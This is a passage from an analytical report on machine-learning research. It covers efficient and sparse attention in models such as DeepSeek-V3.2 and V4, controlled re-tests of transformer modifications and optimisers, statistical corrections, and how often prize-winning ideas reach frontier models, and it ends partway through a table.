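Better evidence came in 2022, when Tay and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Which architecture performed best depended on size, but the ordinary transformer improved most reliably as models grew. Performer, the linear-attention method in the comparison, scaled poorly.

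The baseline improved as well. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) noticed that much of the time chips took to compute attention went to moving the n × n table of scores between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Their FlashAttention never stores the whole table. It works through the keys in blocks and keeps three things for each query: the largest score so far, M; the running sum of exp(score − M); and the running output. When a block contains a larger score, M′, the program multiplies the old sum and output by exp(M − M′) before adding the new block's terms. The result is exact, and the memory needed grows with n instead of n². GPT-2 trained up to three times faster with FlashAttention than with a common implementation.

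Dao and colleagues found that some approximate methods became faster than even FlashAttention once inputs reached between 512 and 1,024 tokens. But developers had little reason to accept lower accuracy in order to speed up attention, which took up a small part of the total computation. Anyone who scored this family of methods in late 2022 would probably have called it a false positive, except for the sparse layers in GPT-3.

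### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020. Anthropic's Claude accepted 100,000 in May 2023, and Google announced a version of Gemini that accepted a million in February 2024. Then reasoning models began writing tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and AI agents began accumulating long records of files and tool outputs. At these lengths, attention takes more computation than everything else in a standard layer.

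DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that selects tokens by content, as Reformer does, but with a trained scorer instead of random hashing. A small "lightning indexer" gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_(t,j) · max(0, q_(t,j) · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, which have their own short queries and keys. Full attention then applies only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token input.

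DeepSeek converted an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, using 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate how full attention distributed its weight. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the converted model did not perform substantially worse than the original on short or long inputs, and that users of a public chatbot comparison site rated the two similarly.

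The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so total computation remains quadratic in input length. *IndexCache* (2026) reports that each comparison takes about an order of magnitude less computation, but that the indexers still account for a significant share of attention computation on long inputs. Suppose V3.2's indexer has 64 heads of 128 numbers each, the size DeepSeek gives for its next model. At a million tokens, its 61 layers would then need roughly 61 × 64 × 128 × 1,000,000, or about 500 billion, multiplications for each new token, compared with about 37 billion for the model's active parameters.

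### Two kinds of compression in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attacks this cost by shortening the list before anything searches it. The model merges neighbouring tokens into single entries, each of which serves as both key and value. For a block of tokens, the merged entry is

C_block = Σ_j S_j ⊙ C_j, with S = softmax over the block of (Z_j + B_j)

C_j is token j's entry, and Z_j contains weights that the network computes from the token. B_j is a learned adjustment for the token's position in the block, and ⊙ multiplies number by number, so each of the 512 numbers in an entry has its own weights. An important token can therefore dominate its block. For example, if four tokens have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one of these numbers, with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the merged value is 2.8.

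Most layers alternate between two versions of this idea. Compressed Sparse Attention merges lightly and then uses an indexer to select entries. Heavily Compressed Attention merges so much text into each entry that the layer can afford to read them all. For V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, the settings work out as follows at a million tokens:

| | Compressed Sparse Attention | Heavily Compressed Attention |
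|---|---|---|
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries in the list | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries each query reads | the best 1,024 | all |
| Recent tokens read uncompressed | 128 | 128 |

In the lightly compressed version, each entry also draws on the previous block, so neighbouring entries overlap. The sparse layers can find a particular sentence, while the heavily compressed ones presumably provide a rough summary of the whole text. The uncompressed window is needed because a query can't read its own compressed block, which would include later tokens.

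Only about half the layers have an indexer, and each searches a quarter as many entries. In the rough calculation, scoring falls from 500 billion multiplications per token to about 60 billion, and DeepSeek does them in four-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's total computation per token and 10% of its cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. V4's cache is about 2% the size of the common cache arrangement described earlier, or 5 gigabytes instead of 250.

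These are DeepSeek's own estimates, and they count each low-precision operation as a fraction of an operation, so part of the saving comes from using less precise numbers rather than doing fewer calculations. The comparison also somewhat favors V4, because DeepSeek adapted V3.2 to inputs of 128,000 tokens, not a million. But V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), so its saving in attention is larger than the total saving.

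DeepSeek admitted that the design was complicated and simplified it within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) drops the heavily compressed version. Only four of the model's 40 layers search the whole input. Four others search a shortlist of at most 16,384 positions, 30 reuse an earlier layer's selection, and two have only the local window. Lengthening the input from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The part of the cache that grows with the input takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model also contains Engram, the look-up memory DeepSeek published in January.

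DeepSeek's training shows growing confidence in sparse attention. For V3.2, the company added it to a finished model. For V4-Flash, it used full attention for the first trillion of 32 trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention. For V4.1-Flash, it used sparse attention from the start.

Zhipu built DeepSeek's method into GLM-5 in early 2026, and Meituan's LongCat team published its own variant, *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), in August.

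### Linear hybrids and MiniMax's change of mind

Linear attention has returned too, in models that keep some layers of full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, use three linear layers for every full one. The linear layers have a better memory than Performer's, which only ever adds to its running totals. In Kimi Linear the memory S changes by

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) · D_t · S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

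D_t makes old content fade. The bracket removes some of what the memory already holds under the key k_t, and the last term writes the new value there. The occasional full-attention layers can retrieve exact details that this memory has lost. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear beat full attention when both were trained with the same recipe, reduced the cache by up to 75%, and generated text up to six times faster at a million tokens. The model had 48 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active, well below frontier scale.

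MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had instead gone back to full attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but M2, released that October, used full attention throughout. Haohai Sun, M2's head of pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* In small experiments, and on the standard tests of the time, the hybrid of linear and full attention had looked as good as full attention alone. At larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. MiniMax found a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun could not tell whether the match would hold at still larger scale, or what other weaknesses the tests had missed.

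His other reasons were practical. In theory, linear attention should take less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but it is more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and the chips running it are often idle while they wait for data. Developers also still had to make it work with the standard methods for cutting the cost of serving a model, such as reusing the cache when many requests begin with the same text.

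MiniMax also tried to convert a partly trained model to sliding windows, and performance got worse as inputs grew. Sun thought the heads that retrieve distant text form early in training and later training can hardly change them. DeepSeek's conversion may have gone better because its indexer can select any token, however distant, and learned first from the full attention it was replacing.

The decision worried people working on hybrids. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) wrote that his team was betting on hybrids and might be wasting its compute. He updated the post the next day to cover Kimi Linear.

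MiniMax was still able to build a competitive model without efficient attention. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes full attention in all 62 layers and inputs of up to 196,608 tokens, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) claims frontier-tier results in coding and agent tasks for the latest version. But Sun had predicted that the benefits of efficient attention would emerge as inputs grew, and MiniMax has since changed direction again. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports a planned successor with sparse attention and a claimed 15.6-fold increase in response speed.

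### Cheaper long inputs and higher capability

None of this means that efficient attention makes a model more intelligent. The best evidence comes from comparing V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus, because sparse attention was the only architectural change between them. The two performed about equally. V3.2 scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long documents, but it had also been trained on nearly a trillion more tokens.

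Equal performance for less compute still counts as a capability gain under the definition used here. The size of the gain depends on the length of the input, and is close to zero for a 500-word question. V4's results are weaker evidence about the effect of attention, because DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimiser and the connections between layers, and published no full-attention model of the same size for comparison.

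Reducing the compute needed for long inputs can raise capability indirectly, by letting a model write out more reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports V4-Pro's scores in three modes, with room for 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition for school students, the scores were 31.7%, 94.0% and 95.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they were 7.7%, 34.5% and 37.7%. DeepSeek trained the modes differently, so length is not the only cause of the improvement. Most of the improvement came by 128,000 tokens, a length that developers had already reached with full attention. In a standard layer of V4-Pro's width, attention would take about 0.2 times as much compute as the rest of the layer at 8,000 tokens, 3 times as much at 128,000 and 9 times as much at 384,000. Sparse attention reduces the compute needed for this kind of reasoning,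 which matters most when a developer runs it millions of times, in training or for customers.

A model can also accept a million tokens without using them well. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro's ability to find specified passages was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how its model computes attention, so outsiders can't tell whether the best result came from an efficient method.

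### Which of the early methods survive

The family as a whole has delivered, but most of the methods that attracted attention in 2020 have not:

| Method | Observed use in prominent open-weight models by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longformer's sliding window | common, but combined with attention that reaches further (Gemma, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4) |
| BigBird's random links | none |
| Reformer's hashing | none |
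| Linformer's fixed projection | none |
| Performer's random features | none, though other linear attention is in use (Qwen3-Next) |
| Mamba | in hybrids with some full attention (Nvidia's Nemotron 3, IBM's Granite 4.0) |

It is fair to give Longformer some credit, because Google's report on Gemma 2 cites it as a source of the sliding window. The other methods resemble later ones, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Linformer and DeepSeek-V4 both merge many keys into few, but Linformer's mixing weights are the same for every text, while DeepSeek's depend on the tokens and its list of merged keys grows with the input. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't trace its compression to Linformer. Reformer avoided comparing all pairs of tokens, which was the aim in 2020, whereas DeepSeek's indexer compares all pairs with little computation for each, which proved good enough.

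### Asking when the idea would pay

In 2020, the useful way to judge efficient attention was to work out the conditions under which it would help and whether those conditions were coming. Attention takes as much compute as the rest of a standard layer when the input length in tokens is six times the model's width, which is 4,608 tokens for BERT and 43,008 for DeepSeek. Anyone could have calculated that shortcuts would help very little at 512 tokens and a great deal at a million.

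Input length was harder to forecast, and the recent trend was misleading. The largest GPT-2 had a width of 1,600 and took inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, for a ratio of 0.11. GPT-3 doubled the length but was almost eight times as wide, so the ratio fell to 0.03. Over the next four years, the longest inputs that developers offered grew almost 500-fold. There was reason to expect some growth, since books and large programs run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. But input length also depended partly on the research itself. Developers had little reason to collect long training texts while long inputs were impractical, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing full attention, helped make them practical.

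The calculation also applies equally to every method that reduces the compute attention needs. It would have made Linformer and sliding windows look equally promising, and only experiments at larger scale could show which was better. MiniMax's hybrid passed the small experiments, which suggests that the scale has to be large.

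## Re-testing claimed gains under one training recipe

MiniMax found the weakness in its hybrid by testing it again at a larger scale. Most new methods never get a second test like that. The only evidence for them comes from their inventors' experiments, which use different data, code and settings, so nobody can compare one claimed gain with another. Researchers remove these differences in a controlled re-test, where they change one thing at a time in a standard model and train every version on the same data with the same settings.

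Published gains often shrink or vanish when the methods are re-tested under one training recipe. The inventors may have used a weak baseline, or tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline. They may have trained their method only once and been lucky. The gain may exist only in small models, or the method may lower the loss without improving performance on practical tasks.

### Fifty-one variants of one transformer

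The standard reference is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), in which Narang and colleagues list results for 51 variants of a baseline transformer with 223 million parameters. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, news summarisation and factual question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. All but a few variants had about as many parameters as the baseline or needed about as much compute.

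The number of successes depends on what counts as one. A count of their published results gives:

| Criterion | Variants that meet it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Lower final loss than the baseline | 15 |
| Lower loss, and better scores on all three tasks and on translation | 6 |
| The same, with no more parameters than the baseline | 4 |

The six cover three ideas. SwiGLU, GeGLU and ReGLU are versions of the same gated activation function. RMS normalisation is a simpler way to keep the signals inside a network in a steady range. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which have three to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

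All three ideas are now common in leading open models, so a test on a small model picked out methods that lasted. But it was not an independent prediction, because Noam Shazeer, one of Narang's co-authors, had helped to develop both the gated activations and the mixture-of-experts transformer. Narang and colleagues noticed that the successful changes tended to be minor, to add parameters or computation, or to have been invented in the same code the test used.

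Fixed settings can be unfair to a method that needs different ones. Narang and colleagues examined this with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of using a different layer each time. An eighth of the way through training, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on 2.40. The best reached 2.265, which closed about three-fifths of the gap, mainly by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and so removing most of the idea being tested. It also made the model slightly larger.

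They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. Half of them replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

### Seed noise and the problem of nineteen tests

Researchers call the variation between training runs of the same model seed noise, because a number called the seed determines each run's random starting values. Narang and colleagues trained the baseline five times for an eighth of the full length, and the loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across those runs. SwiGLU's loss was 0.055 lower than the baseline's, or eleven standard deviations. Swish's loss was 0.004 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

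In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer methods. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* compares a baseline model of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 modified versions. The baseline already includes SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which were among the successes of 2021, so newer methods have to improve on them. The team trained each model on 23 billion tokens and then tested it on 12 standard benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and reading.

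Three runs of the baseline had average scores of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, for a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The study expresses every other result as

z = (score − 48.29) / 0.21,

the distance from the baseline in units of noise. Six modifications scored more than 2 on this scale:

| Modification | Score at 1.2 billion parameters | z | p-value after correction | Lead over the baseline at 3 billion |
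|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 49.22 | 4.5 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| HybridNorm | 48.96 | 3.2 | 0.03 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | 48.82 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | 48.80 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Squared ReLU | 48.78 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Selective Attention | 48.74 | 2.2 | 0.61 | 1.1 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the baseline if the modification made no difference. Researchers often accept anything below 5%, which is reasonable for a single test. With 19 tests, each useless method gets its own 5% chance of passing. If none of the 19 worked and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

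1 − 0.95^19 = 0.62.

So a researcher who tried 19 worthless ideas would more likely than not have something to publish. (In the Tencent study, a result could also count as significant by being unusually bad. Half of the 5% therefore covers false failures, and the chance of at least one false improvement is nearer 38%.)

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This raises QK-Norm's p-value from 0.012 to 0.23, which is no longer significant. Only Softpick and HybridNorm remain significant after the correction. Softpick is a small change to attention. The Tencent version subtracts a constant from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero, so the model ignores weak matches entirely. HybridNorm moves one of the normalisation steps in each layer.

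Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the configurations at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed from all three random starts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000. Bad luck is unlikely to explain failures so close together, and the researchers attribute them to a known weakness of this arrangement in deeper networks. Softpick was therefore the only one of 19 modifications to pass both tests.

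Even this success depends on the choice of statistics. The z-scores rely on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two groups of runs directly, which gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 gives 0.10, so Softpick fails too.

But the correction can also hide real gains. Five of the six modifications finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all five beat the baseline there, as did two combinations of methods that had not stood out at 1.2 billion. The 3-billion baseline was a single run, but if the noise is similar at both sizes, that run would have had to fall more than four standard deviations below its true average to make all seven look good. Several of these methods therefore probably help a little. Squared ReLU, for example, fails the correction, yet Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use it.

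The smaller experiment was much worse at ranking the methods than at separating good ones from bad ones. The best configuration at 3 billion parameters, which combined QK-Norm with GeGLU, ranked seventh at 1.2 billion.

### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

The clearest evidence on baselines comes from optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a network's parameters. The usual choice is AdamW, which changes each parameter w at every step by

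w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w.

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares, so each parameter's step size adjusts to the usual size of its own gradients. The learning rate η sets the overall step size, the weight decay λ pulls parameters towards zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Several papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimiser separately on the smaller models, varying one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating this until nothing helped. For the largest models, they extrapolated the best settings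 from the smaller ones.

They measured speed by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the amount of training data D,

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β,

and working out how much data AdamW would need to match a rival. If a rival reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the rival's speedup is 1.3. This is the compute-equivalent gain with data in place of compute.

No optimiser had a speedup above 1.4. Muon, which adjusts whole tables of parameters together instead of one parameter at a time, was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in small models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Even that figure may overstate Muon's value, because it counts only the data used, and each step with an optimiser of this kind can take up to 10% more computation.

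Much of the gain that disappeared on re-testing had come from a poorly tuned baseline. Many of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings, including a learning rate of 0.0006, from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate for a model of 100 million parameters made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many papers had claimed for a new optimiser.

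A comparison can also be unfair when every optimiser gets the same settings. Lion, a simpler optimiser that needs less memory, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Some faults are hard to spot. Sophia's inventors tuned the learning rate for AdamW properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW look much lower than it is with shuffled data. In the re-test, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters.

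Rankings also depend on when in training researchers compare the methods. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw optimisers change rank as this happened. Similarly, in the 2021 results, a variant called mixture of softmaxes was behind the baseline after an eighth of the training but ahead at the end.

Careful re-tests can still disagree. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov and colleagues also compared 11 optimisers with extensive tuning, but found that AdEMAMix and Mars outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars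 are good at averaging out noise. Each ranking holds, but only under the conditions tested, so a frontier developer would need to know which conditions are closer to its own.

### Lower loss without better answers

Most re-tests rank methods by loss, because loss takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than test scores. In the 2021 study, the rank correlation between loss and task performance was 0.87 for language understanding but only 0.69 for factual questions. Some methods were far off the trend. Transparent attention, which adds extra connections between distant layers, had a final loss only 2% higher than the baseline's, but it scored 54 on language understanding, compared with the baseline's 72.

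The Tencent study found a larger gap with sigmoid attention, which scores each earlier token separately instead of making the weights sum to 1. Its loss was also about 2% above the baseline, but its average score fell by 16 points. The exact size of that drop is doubtful, because the study's description of the individual tests accounts for at most 11 points. Even a drop of 11 points is many times the seed noise, and a ranking by loss would have missed most of it.

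Differences between good optimisers are smaller, but here too the one with the lowest loss does not always score best on tasks. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) compared three optimisers in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*. Sophia reached the lowest loss, but AdamW gave the best results on tasks. In the largest models that Wen and colleagues trained, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but a slightly lower average task score (67.0 against 67.2).

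### Taking a method apart

A re-test can also show that a gain is real but comes from a different part of the method than the one credited. A recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. Posts about it on X received more than four million views. With only 27 million parameters, it reportedly solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where a system must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Sapient credited a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details.

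ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, re-examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM solved 32% of puzzles that were not public, so the result largely held up. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

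The gain actually came from feeding the model's answer back into it several times so that it could correct its mistakes, a procedure that the paper had barely described. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using repeated passes in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one, even when both had only a single pass to answer.

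ARC Prize also found that the model depended heavily on training on the example grids of the puzzles it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on only those grids, it still scored 31%, compared with the original 41%. The model identifies each puzzle by a learned code, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training. This makes the result much less relevant to general-purpose AI than the headline figure made it seem.

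*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) supports this account, citing two separate studies that found the two-module hierarchy was not the main cause of the performance. One of those studies introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler variant, and won ARC Prize's award for the best paper of 2025. The re-test showed that the loop was the part of the idea worth pursuing. ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a design that still performed poorly in 2021 after 25 attempts at tuning.

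### When the re-test is wrong

In the Tencent study, hyper-connections scored two points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, a gap almost ten times the variation between random seeds, and failed to finish training at 3 billion. Yet DeepSeek uses a form of them in V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters.

The method changes how layers pass information on. In an ordinary transformer, each layer F adds its output to its input:

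x_next = x + F(x)

This residual connection lets a signal travel unchanged through a deep network. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single signal with n parallel streams, typically four, stacked in a table X:

X_next = B · X + C · F(A · X)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. The network learns all three. They add little arithmetic because there are only four streams, while each contains thousands of numbers.

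Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found in *mHC* that the full method lowered the loss by 0.027, and that the mixing step, B, accounted for 0.022 of that on its own. The Tencent version had no mixing step. It used two streams, an ordinary one and a slow-moving average of layer outputs, because the code shared by all the methods gave no access to what the full version needs. Zhao and colleagues disclosed this in an appendix, but their main results list the method simply as "HyperConnections". Their test left out the part responsible for about four-fifths of the gain, so its result is weak evidence about hyper-connections.

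The study also wrongly states that DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections. DeepSeek's papers contradict this. *DeepSeek-V4* presents the new connections as an upgrade over V3, and Xie and colleagues cite the V3 report as an example of a model with ordinary residual connections. The study's claim that the inventors had tested hyper-connections at 671 billion parameters probably comes from the same confusion.

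However, the instability was a real problem even in the full method. The signal passes through a different B at every layer, so amplification compounds. If each layer enlarged the signal by 14%, 60 layers would enlarge it about 2,600 times. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times, and the loss suddenly jumped around step 12,000.

They required the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, and their total stays the same. The program produces such a table by making all entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. For two streams, a table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) becomes approximately (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63). Streams with values of 10 and 2 then become about 7.1 and 4.9, which still total 12. Multiplying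 tables of this kind gives another of the same kind, so the limit holds at any depth. In practice, 20 rounds of rescaling are not quite exact, and the largest amplification was about 1.6.

Xie and colleagues compared the designs at 27 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, including these four:

| Benchmark | Ordinary connections | Hyper-connections | Constrained version (mHC) |
|---|---|---|---|
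| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Both versions beat ordinary connections on all eight, and the constrained version added 6.7% to training time. The developers reported these figures themselves, and the advantage in loss shrank slightly as the models grew. But DeepSeek then used the design in its largest model. Hyper-connections therefore count as a success under the adoption rule, since DeepSeek names them as the source of the mechanism.

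The results for attention residuals are harder to interpret. In this method, which the team behind Moonshot's Kimi models proposed in March 2026, each layer sets how much it takes from every earlier layer. Zhao and colleagues checked their code against the published formula line by line, and the method still lost six points at 1.2 billion parameters and nearly seven at 3 billion. The Kimi team had reported gains in a larger mixture-of-experts model, a type the Tencent study did not include. The method may need that kind of model, or training settings that the shared recipe did not provide. It would help if researchers outside Moonshot trained a large mixture-of-experts model with and without the method.

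The extrapolation for Muon is open to similar doubt. Wen and colleagues predicted from 16 training runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a 7-billion-parameter model. But Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek used Muon for V4 and credited it with faster and more stable training. The prediction may be wrong, or Muon's main benefit may be stability, which a comparison of final losses doesn't measure. Or both companies may have gained little from the switch.

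A shared recipe therefore gives stronger evidence for a method than against it. A method that wins without special treatment has passed a demanding test, provided its lead exceeds the noise. A method that loses may have needed different settings or a larger model, or the re-testers may have implemented only part of it. The last is the easiest to check, because inventors often publish experiments that remove one component at a time. DeepSeek had published such experiments for hyper-connections about five months before the re-test appeared.

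## Counting how often hailed ideas deliver

A success rate is the share of ideas in a defined group that delivered. We can't calculate one from the four cases in this report, because they were chosen as well-known disappointments and nobody has counted the other ideas hailed in the same years. The four cases are consistent with very different rates. If people hailed ten ideas and only these four disappointed, the success rate was 60%. If they hailed a hundred and 96 disappointed, it was 4%. Some of the four had also delivered by October 2026, architecture search in a small way and efficient attention in a larger one.

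### Choosing the denominator

The rate at which ideas deliver could be measured across all published ideas, all ideas whose inventors claim a gain, or only hailed ideas. For all published ideas, the rate is certainly tiny. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and accepted 1,898, according to a press release from NeurIPS (2020). Barnett's catalogue lists 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, some more than ten years old. Even if all 36 had come from the 2020 conference, they would be about 2% of its accepted papers. But this rate is not very informative, because many papers prove theorems, build datasets or solve specialised problems and were never meant to improve frontier models.

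Ideas that claim a gain are a more useful group, and the two large re-tests of transformer modifications cover some of them. Their results depend heavily on where one sets the bar:

| Re-test | What counts as success | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | lower final loss than the baseline | 15 of 51 | 29% | 19% to 43% |
| 2021 | lower loss, and better scores on every task | 6 of 51 | 12% | 6% to 23% |
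| 2026 | score more than two standard deviations above the baseline | 6 of 19 | 32% | 15% to 54% |
| 2026 | significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction | 5 of 19 | 26% | 12% to 49% |
| 2026 | significant after the Bonferroni correction | 2 of 19 | 11% | 3% to 31% |
| 2026 | the same, and trained successfully at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% | 1% to 25% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a range around a rate based on few cases. For k successes in n tries it gives

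[ k + z²/2 ± z · √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With one success in 19 tries, this is (2.92 ± 2.71) / 22.84, or 0.9% to 24.6%. A result of 1 in 19 therefore fits a world in which one idea in a hundred works about as well as it fits a world in which one in four does.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient than Bonferroni's because it limits the expected share of false successes among the methods that pass, whereas Bonferroni's limits the chance of even one. The lenient version is probably better for estimating a rate, because one lucky pass among several hardly changes the total. Someone deciding whether to build a particular method into an expensive model has more reason to use the stricter correction.

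Judging by adoption leads to yet another result. At least four of the 19 are used in large open-weight models even though they did not meet the Bonferroni threshold: squared ReLU (Nemotron-4), hyper-connections (DeepSeek-V4), QK-Norm (Alibaba's Qwen3) and gated attention (Qwen3-Next). Softpick, the only method that passed both tests, has no known use in a leading model.

The intervals account for chance only if the tested methods are a random sample, and they are not. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* describes its set as curated. It includes only methods with at least one published evaluation in a model of half a billion parameters or more, which leaves out ideas that never reached that scale. Three of the 19 entries are combinations of methods. The researchers also added four methods to make their mix of categories resemble that of 2021, and three of those four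 were among the six that beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. Without the additions, the count would have been 3 of 15 (20%) instead of 6 of 19 (32%).

The methods are also not independent. Three of the six successes on the stricter 2021 criterion are versions of the same activation function, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. Most of the methods in both studies were published proposals that nobody had hailed as breakthroughs.

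### A count of prize-winning papers

Conference prizes are a better source of hailed ideas, because a committee picks the winners before anyone knows how they will turn out. This report's own small count covers the main awards at NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021 and at ICLR in 2021, excluding honourable mentions. They went to 23 papers: four at NeurIPS in 2018 (listed in Synced's *NeurIPS 2018 Opens; Best Papers Announced*, 2018), two in 2019, three in 2020 and six in 2021, plus eight at ICLR in 2021.

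These papers came through a highly selective process. At NeurIPS, two committee members read each of the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, and the committee shortlisted nine and chose three (NeurIPS, 2020). *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar process that reduced 62 papers to six. ICLR chose eight winners from a programme of 860 papers (Titov, Murray and colleagues, 2021). The committees looked for insight, creativity, rigour and lasting influence. Their published criteria don't include whether a paper will make AI more capable, so a winner that adds nothing to frontier models may still have been what the committee wanted.

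More than half of the winners did not propose a new method in the relevant sense. Eight are theory or measurement papers, such as a proof about which tasks a reward can specify and a way to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human text. Another four contain a new algorithm, but their main achievement is a proof about it. One of the 2019 winners, for example, gave an efficient way to learn a dividing line between two classes of data when some of the labels are wrong. The conference praised its "tremendous progress on a long-standing open problem" (Synced, 2019), and a list in the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (2020) classes it as theoretical.

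That leaves ten new methods and GPT-3, which is hard to classify:

| Prize-winning work | What it proposed | Known use in frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-delusional Q-learning (NeurIPS 2018) | a correction to a standard way of learning from rewards | none |
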